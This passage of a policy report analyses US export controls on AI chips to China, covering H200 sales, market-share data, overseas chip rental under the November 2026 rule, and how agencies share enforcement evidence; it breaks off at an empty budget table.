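The premium is easier to interpret alongside sales of Chinese chips.

| | Sales of Chinese chips rise | Sales of Chinese chips fall |
|---|---|---|
| Premium rises | Demand is outgrowing supply, or a crackdown is pushing buyers towards Chinese chips that can't fully replace Nvidia's | Both sources are short, for example because of a crackdown and a memory shortage |
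| Premium falls | Chinese chips have improved enough to win buyers, or all sources are growing faster than demand | Smuggled or lawfully imported chips are displacing Chinese ones, or demand is weakening |

In the first half of 2026, the premium rose while Huawei's shipments grew from just over 300,000 chips to 572,000. This fits the top left cell, because Chinese supply was growing but not replacing everything buyers wanted.

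A falling premium would be much harder to interpret, because it could be good or bad news for the controls. Other evidence can help separate the causes:

- **More smuggling.** Online sellers should multiply, and gaps between countries' customs records should widen.
- **Better Chinese chips.** Companies that are free to buy Nvidia chips should choose Chinese ones anyway.
- **More lawful imports.** Nvidia's reported revenue from China should rise.
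- **Weaker demand.** Rents should fall for every kind of chip, including Chinese ones.

Expectations alone can also affect the market. Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips seemed to drop when Washington lifted its restrictions on H20 exports in July 2025. Beijing then restricted H20 imports, and it is unclear whether smuggling recovered.

### The H200 sales record

A lack of sales is easy to misread, as the H200 shows. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow exports of the chip to China, partly to make Huawei face American competition in China. By that Friday, David Sacks, who had backed the decision, was saying that China was rejecting the chip. He based this on news reports, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

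At first the sales record seemed to support Sacks. On 24 February 2026 David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a House committee that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the same to a Senate subcommittee in April. *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick’s statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) describes a letter pressing him for a clearer answer.

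On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing that shipments had begun but were "very few", Shepardson and Freifeld report. His prepared statement for the hearing is *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). BIS had by then approved roughly $10 billion in licences tied to the chip, according to Legis1. Kessler did not disclose the number of chips, but FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) argues that even a limited number is a serious risk.

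Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales for the quarter to 25 October, which would be about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. In November the company announced that it had stopped shipping these chips, and it left them out of its sales forecast (Reuters).

Prices suggest that Chinese companies wanted the H200 all along, although an analyst who looked only at sales might conclude that they did not want it in February, wanted it in the autumn and then lost interest again. At the end of October, a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one source in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). This is a single quoted price and may not have led to a sale, but it matches the other price rises.

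### How Beijing holds back purchases

The main obstacle came from China. After Washington approved H200 exports, Beijing told customs officers to block the chips at the border, according to Tom's Hardware. The American licence conditions also played a part, since Pan and colleagues reported in April that the two governments still disagreed on the terms of sale.

Beijing later relaxed its position slightly. AsiaOne cites a July report by The Information that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Total approvals might stay below 200,000 chips, and the companies were to prioritize Chinese processors for inference (running trained models). By November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s.

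Beijing wants companies to stop depending on Nvidia, yet it made an exception for training. It apparently thinks Chinese chips are adequate for much inference but that its leading developers still need some American chips for training.

AsiaOne's sources also said that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland. Their combined compute would equal about a fifth of ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China can use. But the number is hard to reconcile with the American figures. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $18 billion, whereas BIS had approved $10 billion in licences by July and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales for the following quarter. The chips needed licences even to reach Hong Kong, because American rules treat it like the mainland. BIS may have approved many more licences after July, Nvidia may not yet have counted the chips as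 sold, or the sources may have overstated the number.

The replacement ratio's figure for compute withheld should exclude any H200s that Washington has licensed but Beijing is keeping out, and its figure for compute regained should exclude Huawei chips bought in their place.

Beijing might not be blocking American chips if Washington had not restricted them first, but no market data can show how far Beijing would have gone without the controls.

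Orders for weaker Nvidia products are further evidence that buyers still want the company's chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 a card.

### What market shares count

The widely quoted 2025 market shares of 41 percent for Chinese suppliers and 55 percent for Nvidia come from an IDC report that Reuters saw and described on 1 April 2026 (carried by Khaleej Times). Those shares correspond to about 1.65 million cards shipped by Chinese suppliers and 2.2 million by Nvidia. AMD shipped another 160,000.

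Huawei shipped 812,000 of the Chinese cards, close to the roughly 800,000 that Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis estimate. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head shipped 265,000 and Baidu's Kunlunxin about 116,000. Many of the T-Head and Kunlunxin cards probably went to their parent companies' own data centres, so they are weak evidence of what customers would buy if they could choose freely. Many local governments building computing centres in 2025 also had implicit instructions to "buy Chinese".

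Nvidia's shipments fell 44 percent from a year earlier to 678,000 in the first half of 2026, according to IDC (TechNode). Hardly any of these can have been H200s, given Kessler's testimony in July, and Beijing was also restricting the H20. Most were therefore probably older stock, smuggled chips or weaker cards that need no licence.

Forecasts for 2026 differ even more. In December 2025 Bernstein expected Nvidia's share to fall to 8 percent, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025). TrendForce (2026), another market research firm, expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 90 percent of the "high-end" market. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts 2.12 million high-end Chinese chips for data centres.

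| Source | Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 2025 | Nvidia 55%, Chinese suppliers 41% | Cards shipped |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | Nvidia 34%, Huawei 28% | Cards shipped |
| Bernstein | 2026, forecast | Nvidia 8%, Huawei about 50% | AI chip market |
| TrendForce | 2026, forecast | Chinese suppliers nearly 90% | "High-end" chips |
| DIGITIMES | 2026, forecast | 2.12 million Chinese chips | High-end data-centre chips |

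Definitions probably explain much of the disagreement. DIGITIMES expects growth of 136 percent, which implies about 900,000 Chinese chips in 2025. That is little more than half of IDC's count, so DIGITIMES must be leaving out many weaker cards. Whether a count includes Nvidia's 678,000 cards matters even more. If AMD's share was still 4 percent, removing Nvidia's cards from IDC's total would raise the Chinese share from about 62 to 94 percent, with the number of Chinese chips unchanged.

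The order for 3 million RTX Pro cards could instead make Nvidia's share jump if IDC counts the RTX Pro 5500, even though each card is much weaker than an H200. The whole market was only about 2 million cards in the first half of 2026.

These shares do not show what buyers use the chips for. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese suppliers had passed 50 percent of the market by July 2026, but that developers still mostly used Nvidia chips to train the most advanced models.

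### Tenders and company accounts

Chinese universities and public bodies publish notices for many of their purchases, often with the chip model, price and supplier. On 21 October 2026, for example, Northwestern Polytechnical University named a supplier for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each (EconoTimes, *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment*, 2026). The notice did not show whether the cards had arrived or where they came from.

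Such notices are a good check on what traders say about prices. Eight cards at the university's price would cost 3.5 million yuan, well below the 6 million quoted for an eight-chip server that month. The two prices may be consistent, because a server also includes processors, memory and networking, and its H200s are usually a faster version than the plug-in card. These differences are a reason not to treat the server quote as the price of the chips alone.

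Tenders are less useful for estimating quantities. The largest buyers are private internet companies that don't have to publish their orders, while public bodies are under the most pressure to buy Chinese chips. A shift towards Huawei in public tenders could reflect new instructions to do so. It would be more persuasive evidence of substitution if the tenders let suppliers offer any chip that met a stated performance level, and Huawei won on price.

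Company accounts are harder to fake than press statements because listed companies can face penalties for misleading investors. Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU designer, reported revenue of 1.736 billion yuan ($257 million) for the first half of 2026, up 147 percent. Its gross profit rose 104 percent to 989 million yuan (Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026)).

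Those figures imply that gross profit fell from 69 to 57 percent of revenue. If buyers had been desperate enough to pay Moore Threads any price, the margin would more likely have risen. Costlier memory, stronger competition or a move to cheaper products could explain the fall. The company is also still small, with six-month revenue about a ninth of what Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in three months.

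### Statements about shortage

Most public statements about China's chip supply come from people with a stake in the controls or in chip sales.

| Speaker | Claim | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang of Nvidia | The controls cost Nvidia its Chinese market and helped its rivals become "giants" | Wants permission to sell |
| Xu Zhijun of Huawei | Ascend supply falls far short of demand | Wants suppliers to expand, and benefits from seeming popular |
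| David Sacks | China is rejecting the H200 | Had backed the sales |
| Jeffrey Kessler of BIS | "Very few" H200s have gone to China | Defending a policy that many in Congress dislike |
| Chip traders | Prices have doubled or tripled | May be selling at those prices |

Sacks's claim deserved some weight because it weakened the case for a policy he supported, but a speaker with no obvious reason to mislead can still be relying on bad information.

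Huang's admission of defeat helps Nvidia argue for looser rules. In ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), he puts Nvidia's share before the controls at about 95 percent, which is close to Epoch AI's 90 percent and probably about right. But the fall since then does not show that Huawei won customers on quality, because the US and Chinese governments were both restricting Nvidia's sales.

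Evidence of a price rise is more convincing when several independent traders and buyers report similar increases. Reuters and the Financial Times both found that B300 prices had roughly doubled, but they may have spoken to some of the same people.

### Which chips trained which models

AI models are the most visible product of China's compute, so people often treat a strong Chinese model as proof that the controls have failed. That inference requires knowing which chips the developer used, and the evidence is uneven:

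- **Chips bought lawfully.** DeepSeek's technical report for its V3 model, released in December 2024, states that the company trained it on 2,048 H800s.
- **Chinese chips.** Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained a large model, Pangu Ultra MoE, on about 6,000 of its own Ascend processors.
- **Smuggled chips.** The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells to develop its next model. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate this.
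- **Rented chips.** The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in data centres in Southeast Asia.

The developers' own claims are more detailed but selective. Huawei has good reason to publicise a model trained on Ascends, while no company would announce that it had used smuggled chips. The proportions in any list of known cases will therefore be misleading.

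It also matters whether a developer used a chip for training or inference. Semafor reports that some of China's largest technology companies rushed to buy Huawei chips after a new AI model provided evidence that the chips could perform at a very high level. The orders are more informative than the model because the companies were risking their own money, but a chip that runs a model well may still be poor for training one. Tom's Hardware notes that the software for Huawei's chips is still well behind Nvidia's.

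### Why the gap between models is a weak test

In late 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, put the average lag from 2023 to early 2026 at about seven months. A simple model shows why a gap of only months is compatible with controls that withhold a large share of China's compute.

Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. If two developers have equally good algorithms, and the effective compute of leading models grows at a steady rate, then:

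lag in years = log(compute advantage) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year, which is an assumption chosen for illustration.

| American compute advantage | Chinese lag |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 months |
| 4 times | 7.2 months |
| 10 times | 12 months |

In this model, a rule that halves the compute behind a Chinese developer's best AI model sets the developer back by less than four months. Errors in measuring the gap can easily be that large, because different benchmarks give different results and companies don't release every model as soon as they finish it.

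Better algorithms can entirely hide the effect of export controls. If a rule takes away half of a Chinese developer's chips, but the developer finds a method that needs half the compute, it can build the same models as before. The rule still has an effect, because without it the developer could have used the better method on twice as many chips.

Chinese developers can also narrow the gap with American models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models. Narrowing of this kind is weak evidence about China's chip supply, and the gap may widen again if American companies get better at preventing distillation.

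Developers also buy chips some time before they release the models trained on them. BIS restricted the H800 in October 2023, but DeepSeek released V3 fourteen months later using chips it could have bought before the rule, so V3's success was poor evidence about the rule's effect. Likewise, models released in 2026 reveal little about the effect of that spring's smuggling crackdown.

Training a single model also takes only a small part of a country's compute. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s equal 0.07 percent of the 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate. Even a final training run fifty times as large would use less than 4 percent, although the experiments before it also use compute. The controls could therefore greatly reduce China's total compute and still leave one favoured developer with enough chips to compete.

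Pan and colleagues cite a Morgan Stanley note that puts Chinese models' share of the world's token usage at 32 percent in March 2026, up from 5 percent a year earlier. (A token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes.) This doesn't necessarily mean that China has plenty of compute for inference, because many Chinese developers let anyone download their models, and American and European companies can run them on their own Nvidia servers without using any Chinese compute.

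Usage data from servers that Chinese companies run themselves would be more informative, especially alongside their prices and how often they turn customers away. If those companies kept raising prices or limiting access while demand grew, as DeepSeek did after releasing R1, they would probably be short of chips, even if their models scored well.

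## Detecting use of chips rented abroad

A company in Beijing can train a model on restricted Nvidia chips without importing any. It signs a contract with a data centre in, say, Norway, sends its data and code over the internet, runs the job and downloads the finished model. By ChinaTalk's estimates, capacity used this way provides more of China's compute than any other source, including domestic production.

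Most monitoring methods miss the use of chips rented abroad. If the chips are in Norway, for example, customs records correctly show the servers going there, and a location check would confirm that the chips are there. Smuggling estimates start from known violations, but renting was generally lawful until November 2026. An investigator needs to know who is using the chips, and often only the data centre's operator can tell.

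### Renting, owning and borrowing

The simplest arrangement is to rent from a foreign cloud company, which owns the chips and sells time on them. The British company Nscale rented 2,304 Nvidia B200s in Norway to ByteDance, according to a Financial Times report cited in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026).

A Chinese company can also set up a subsidiary abroad that buys chips and runs its own data centre. Or it can get access through a separate partner company that owns the chips or rents them in its own name. The Chinese voice-recognition company iFlyTek rented access to Nvidia's A100s through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

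| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | US position before November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign cloud | The cloud company | No licence needed to rent them out |
| Subsidiary's data centre | The Chinese group | Licence needed to supply the chips, according to BIS |
| Partner | The partner or its supplier | No licence needed if the partner was independent and gave only remote access |

The different treatment of renting and owning goes back to 2009, when BIS advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

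The arrangements can overlap. ByteDance rented Nscale's B200 chips through its Singapore subsidiary, Spring. On BIS's reading of the rules, a supplier would have needed a licence to sell those chips to Spring, but Nscale didn't need one to rent them to Spring.

### The dispute over overseas subsidiaries

On 31 May 2026, BIS published guidance that sellers must get a licence before supplying advanced AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer is. BIS said this had been the rule since November 2023, but administration officials disagreed about whether it had applied continuously since then.

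Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) traces the confusion to the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which moved some existing licence requirements to a different part of the regulations. In May 2025 the administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally restore the old text. Some sellers' lawyers then asked whether the moved requirements were also suspended. On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington, claiming that Chinese companies could now buy the best chips freely through subsidiaries. BIS issued its guidance two days later.

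Within a week, Bloomberg reported that officials were arguing over whether the 2025 decision had accidentally left a gap, and whether companies had used it to ship Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. Tech Times puts the possible gap at nearly 18 months, but only about 12 months passed between the decision and the guidance.

BIS may be right about the law, but it was unclear after May 2025 which requirements were still valid, as Morrison Foerster also says. Any unlicensed shipments to subsidiaries were violations if BIS is right, but some were lawful if its critics are right. China gained the same amount of compute either way, so an estimate of what Chinese companies use abroad should include these chips.

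BIS could fairly easily count the sales made since May 2025 to companies with Chinese parents by asking Nvidia, the server makers and their distributors for their sales records. A seller who believed these sales were lawful had little reason to hide them, so its records should show the real buyers. BIS has not published such a count.

### What section 744.24 requires

The November 2026 rule added a control on rental, 15 C.F.R. 744.24, which restricts the supply of chips to data centres that rent to certain customers. The rule still does not treat the rental itself as an export. Anyone who exports or re-exports covered chips or servers, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to a company that is based in China or whose ultimate parent is based there. The same applies to customers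 from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. BIS reviews applications case by case.

In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that a seller had knowledge if it deliberately avoided finding out. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects exporters and data centres to check whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly.

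If a data centre buys chips for European customers and later rents a significant amount of capacity to a Chinese one, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. The stated consequence of missing the deadline is "future export restrictions", a serious threat to a cloud company that needs new chips every year. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable.

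Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, are exempt. This exemption will be hard to police because the same chips can run a recommender one week and train a language model the next. ByteDance, for example, has a lawful use for recommenders in TikTok and also develops leading AI models. An operator can often see power use and network traffic without seeing the customer's code. Large training runs tend to keep many chips busy and exchanging data for weeks. A recommender's load follows the number of people online, but recommenders also need training.

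The control also seems not to cover chips that stay in the United States, since nobody has exported them. Nanos, Patel and Sherman note in *No Red Flags* (2026) that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on 12 January 2026, would give BIS direct authority over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the bill as covering some foreign use of computers located in the United States.

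### Staying below the threshold

"Significant" means an aggregate TPP (the combined TPP of all the chips) of more than 12,000,000, equivalent to about 758 H100s. A data centre could therefore provide 757 H100s, or a little over 300 B200s, without a licence. ByteDance's 2,304 B200s in Norway total roughly seven times the threshold.

Data centres count as linked, and so share one limit, if a network lets them share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. Suppose a Chinese customer wants the equivalent of 3,000 H100s:

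| Arrangement | Aggregate TPP | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| One site with 3,000 | 47.5 million | Yes |
| Four linked sites with 750 each | 47.5 million together | Yes |
| Four unconnected sites with 750 each | 11.9 million at each | No |

In the last row, the customer has the same computing power but can't easily use it for one large job, because the chips in a big training run have to exchange results constantly. DeepSeek would have needed at least three sites for the 2,048 H800s that trained V3, and connecting the sites well enough to work as one would probably have made them count as linked.

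Running a finished model is much easier to split across sites, because each site can hold its own copy and answer different users. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may now train at home and run their models abroad. The threshold would do little to stop a patient customer from doing this on a modest scale.

It is a bigger obstacle to renting on the present scale. Spreading ChinaTalk's central estimate of 1.03 million H100e over unconnected sites with 757 each would take about 1,360 sites. Widespread splitting should leave traces, such as many operators with Chinese customers renting just under the limit. But each operator would see only its own small contract, so someone would have to match customers across operators by their ultimate parent company.

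The Bureau of Industry and Security's introduction to the rule does not make clear whether the limit applies to each covered customer at a site separately or to all of them together. It refers to compute for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in others. Two unrelated Chinese companies with 500 H100s each would put a data centre over the limit only if their chips are counted together.

### What could reveal a Chinese user

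Nscale's arrangement with ByteDance became public because Nscale wanted to list its shares in the United States. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nscale's filings did not mention ByteDance, but that a supporting document named Spring as a significant customer. Spring accounted for 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. An analyst who has a customer's legal name can look for the customer's owner in company registers and other corporate records.

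Few cases will be this easy, because a private cloud company doesn't have to publish a prospectus, and a customer that supplies 5 percent of revenue may not appear in one. Almost every rental leaves other evidence, but most of it isn't public.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity and ownership | Operator, company registers | The ultimate parent | Nominee owners, and registers that don't list the real owners |
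| Contracts | Operator, customer, lenders | Number of chips, site and duration | Confidentiality clauses |
| Bills and usage logs | Operator, payment banks | Who pays and how much they use | Bank secrecy, and data protection law where logs identify people |
| Power use | Operator, electricity supplier | Whether the servers are running | Does not identify the user |
| Licence applications and reports | BIS | The declared customers and quantities | Officials generally can't publish them |

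Commercial secrecy is a bigger obstacle to disclosing customers' identities than privacy law. Norway applies the European Union's data protection rules, which protect information about people. The names of a corporate customer and its parent company are generally not personal data, though the names of individual owners and staff are. Confidentiality clauses often allow disclosures that the law requires, but a Norwegian operator may doubt that an American request counts as a legal requirement. Because the operator needs American chips, BIS can make disclosure a condition of a licence.

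Power use is most helpful for checking an operator's other claims. A server with eight Blackwells draws 14 kilowatts, so a threshold-sized rental draws 500 to 600 kilowatts, which would be hard to notice in a data centre that uses tens of megawatts. ByteDance's B200s would draw about 4 megawatts. If an operator says that a Chinese customer's servers are idle while the hall that houses them draws that much, the claim is probably false.

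Billing records are better evidence of splitting because they can show that the same bank account is paying for contracts held by seemingly unrelated companies. An operator that sells to a reseller may see only the reseller's name, so the reseller would also have to identify its own customers.

### Making cloud companies identify their customers

Banks have long had to verify their customers' identities, a duty known as "know your customer". The Commerce Department proposed a version for cloud companies, but it was still only a proposal in December 2024, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026), a trade lawyer expects the House bill to require stronger customer checks and records of individual transactions.

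The January 2026 policy on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, already requires the final recipient of licensed chips to screen its customers to prevent remote access by unauthorised parties. The recipient does this screening inside China, where BIS has trouble making inspections.

Nvidia has also reportedly told cloud customers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Nscale would have failed this requirement in 2025. But revenue share is a poor measure of compute, since a very large cloud company could meet the requirement while renting far more chips to Chinese customers than Nscale did.

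The November rule should produce better data if operators apply for licences. *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nscale has to apply to keep serving ByteDance in Norway and Iceland. Applications like this could give BIS its first systematic record of large rentals. The record would still miss operators who lie, rentals under the threshold and recommender systems, which are exempt.

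### How much Chinese companies rent

BIS gave no figure for rented computing power when it announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). ChinaTalk's range of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e is still the most useful public estimate, even though it includes a large allowance for data centres that nobody has identified.

The deals with published chip counts add up to about 2 percent of ChinaTalk's central estimate. Tencent plans to lease about 6,000 GB300s from Nscale in Indonesia, as part of agreements worth about $3 billion between Nscale and Chinese companies (EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026)). At 2.5 H100e per chip, Tencent's GB300s and ByteDance's B200s come to about 21,000 H100e. The Tencent lease may not have begun, so it should not count towards current use.

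SemiAnalysis tracks $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. At the B300 rent of $4.76 per chip per hour reported inside China, that pays for about 300,000 chips for one year or 100,000 for three. 100,000 B300s would be about 250,000 H100e, a quarter of ChinaTalk's estimate. These are only rough estimates, because the business may include other services and some of the contracts had probably not started.

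SemiAnalysis's better-known figure of 1.5 gigawatts covers restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China, not chips rented abroad. Nanos and colleagues also note that their trade figures exclude chips that Malaysian companies own and rent out remotely.

### Whether to leave rental open

Supporters of open rental can argue that it gives the United States more control than any other way China could get compute. The chips stay in a friendly country, the operator knows how much the customer uses, and a government can have the service cut off in a crisis, which is harder to do with a smuggled server in Shenzhen. Rental also earns money for American chipmakers and foreign cloud companies, and gives Chinese developers less reason to buy from Huawei. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* adds that limits on remote access would probably hold back AI development in the United States as well.

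The early response to the rule supports part of this case. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving some of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). But as long as Huawei lacks the memory to make more chips, much of the extra money may only raise prices, and China would replace little of the lost rental capacity in 2027.

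Opponents reply that cutting off access after a customer has trained its model is too late, because the customer can download the model and keep it. The Institute for Security and Technology calls remote access a path of least resistance for companies that can't import chips. If BIS restricts chip shipments to China but not rentals, Chinese developers can rent the same chips abroad.

The claim that rental is easy to observe was also mostly theoretical before November 2026. Operators knew who their customers were, but BIS had no general way to see the operators' records, and ByteDance's largest known rental in Europe became public through a share listing. Requiring operators to report large Chinese customers would have fixed much of this without restricting anyone. The licence requirement can give BIS the same information if it approves some applications and attaches reporting conditions.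 If it refuses nearly all of them, honest operators will drop their Chinese customers, and more of the remaining rental will go through partners, resellers and sites just under the limit, where it is hardest to detect.

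## Who holds the evidence and how it is combined

No single organisation has enough evidence to measure substitution. BIS knows what it has licensed, Nvidia knows what it has sold, and a bank may know who really paid. Much of this evidence is secret, even from other parts of the same government.

### What each holder can see

| Holder | What it can see that others usually can't | Usual delay | What limits sharing |
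|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Licence applications, results of end-use checks, answers to compulsory industry surveys | None for applications, months for checks | Confidentiality of business information |
| Customs offices | Declared contents and recipient of each shipment | Days for officials, weeks for public totals | Confidentiality of individual filings |
| Prosecutors | Seized phones, emails and accounts | Often a year or more | Grand jury secrecy, and the need to protect a case |
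| Banks and FinCEN | Payments between buyers, brokers and front companies | About a month after a bank becomes suspicious | A legal ban on revealing reports |
| Intelligence agencies | Private conversations, internal plans, closed sites | Hours to years | Protection of sources and methods |
| Allied and transit governments | Local company records, sites and permits | Varies | Their own laws and trade interests |
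| Companies | Orders, serial numbers, repair requests | Almost none | Commercial secrecy and fear of prosecution |

Suppose a new company in Singapore buys 500 servers for a data centre in Malaysia. The customs declaration is correct, but most of the buyer's money comes from a firm in Shenzhen, nobody contacts the manufacturer for support, and satellite images show that the data centre has no power connection. Each of these facts could have an innocent explanation, but together they would justify an inspection. However, four different organisations hold them.

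Prosecutors usually have the best evidence about a particular scheme, but the public sees it late. In the Supermicro case, charges came about ten months after the servers prosecutors traced had reached China.

American banks report suspicious payments to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury Department, generally within 30 days of spotting them. Since November 2023, FinCEN and BIS have asked banks to mark reports about export control evasion with a common search term. Dollar payments often pass through American banks even when buyer and seller are both in Asia, so these reports can expose front companies unknown to BIS. The reports reveal little about payments in yuan, and banks can't see whether a shipment contains H100s.

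Intelligence agencies can sometimes learn what a Chinese company says in private about its yields or suppliers. An intercepted message can be wrong, though, for example if a manager is exaggerating output to a superior. Satellite images reveal more about buildings, cooling equipment and power lines than about chips, because two data centres can look alike from above and contain very different processors.

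### Allied and transit governments

Taiwan has records of the servers its factories export and can investigate who ordered chips from TSMC, which could help catch intermediaries like the ones that obtained dies for Huawei. Singapore can examine the accounts and owners of the many trading companies registered there. Its officers joined BIS on the visit to Megaspeed.

Malaysia announced in July 2025 that it would require permits for trade in high-end American AI chips. If companies comply, the permits will record chips leaving the country. Investigators lacked such records when they compared Megaspeed's deliveries with its inventory. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) credited Malaysia with starting to crack down on diversion. He proposed that Washington share information with Malaysia and help it check foreign investors and the real owners of new data centres.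 He also suggested faster customs clearance for chips with anti-diversion features, which would give honest buyers a reason to accept those features.

The Netherlands and Japan know more about China's chip factories. Their companies sell chipmaking machines to China and send engineers to service them, so the companies can learn how many machines are running and which parts wear out, which helps in estimating wafer production. A ban on servicing would probably reduce China's output, but the allies would also lose much of this information.

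Formal cooperation is weakest along the smuggling routes. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates export controls, includes the Netherlands and Japan but not the transit and manufacturing centres of Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore. In April 2024 the Commerce and Justice Departments set up a newer network with Japan and South Korea to share information and prevent illicit technology transfer, according to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (December 2024). That network doesn't include the three centres either, so cooperation with them depends more on individual cases.

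The Malaysian government wants to attract data centres and the Dutch government wants ASML to keep its customers, so neither has much reason to look hard for violations that would lead Washington to tighten its rules.

### What the auditors assessed

GAO's two reviews are the most detailed public accounts of how the US government handles this evidence. The 2024 review found that seven departments help write, apply or enforce the chip rules. Six of them share enforcement information, but only Commerce conducts end-use checks.

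For that review, GAO analysed 145 public comments and interviewed officials, four chip companies, a lawyer and two industry associations. It described how BIS wrote the rules and what companies found difficult about them, but states that it did not assess whether the rules achieved their objectives. BIS officials told GAO that companies were generally complying, since they were submitting the required licence applications. Those applications are reasonable evidence about established exporters but almost none about smugglers, who don't apply.

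The second review, from June 2025, covers BIS's staffing and its work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which also review licence applications. GAO found that the relevant information was spread over several classified and unclassified systems. For example, BIS writes reports on how risky foreign buyers are and stores them on a classified website that few people at Defense and Energy can open. Energy officials said they don't always know that a report exists. Reviewers have sometimes recommended refusing a licence just to start a formal dispute, because BIS then has to give everyone more information.

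Defense officials also named seven licences from which they said BIS had removed agreed conditions without consulting them. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five, saying those conditions either repeated promises the exporter had already made or had nothing to do with the transaction. Some of these removals may have been harmless, but the other departments discovered them only when they looked up old licences as precedents.

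GAO recommended a long-term staffing plan, better access to licence information, consultation before BIS changes conditions, and clearer written guidance on conditions. Commerce agreed with all four recommendations but told GAO in December 2025 that it did not plan to respond further. GAO still lists them all as open.

The June 2025 review covers BIS's licensing of all kinds of goods and doesn't estimate smuggling or Chinese production. Neither review can therefore show whether the chip rules work. In 2024 GAO announced a separate report on how BIS enforces the chip rules and works with foreign partners, which is more relevant to that question.

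### BIS's staff and budget

According to the June 2025 review, BIS processed 53 percent more licence applications in 2023 than in 2013. Its licensing arm had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. Enforcement grew from 171 to 247 positions over the same period. However, more than half of BIS's new positions went to an office that protects American communications and technology supply chains, which is separate from export control work. BIS last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016 and appears to have stopped using it after 2017.

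The government wants a much larger enforcement unit. The bureau-wide figures below come from Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*, and the rest come from Kessler's July testimony.

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
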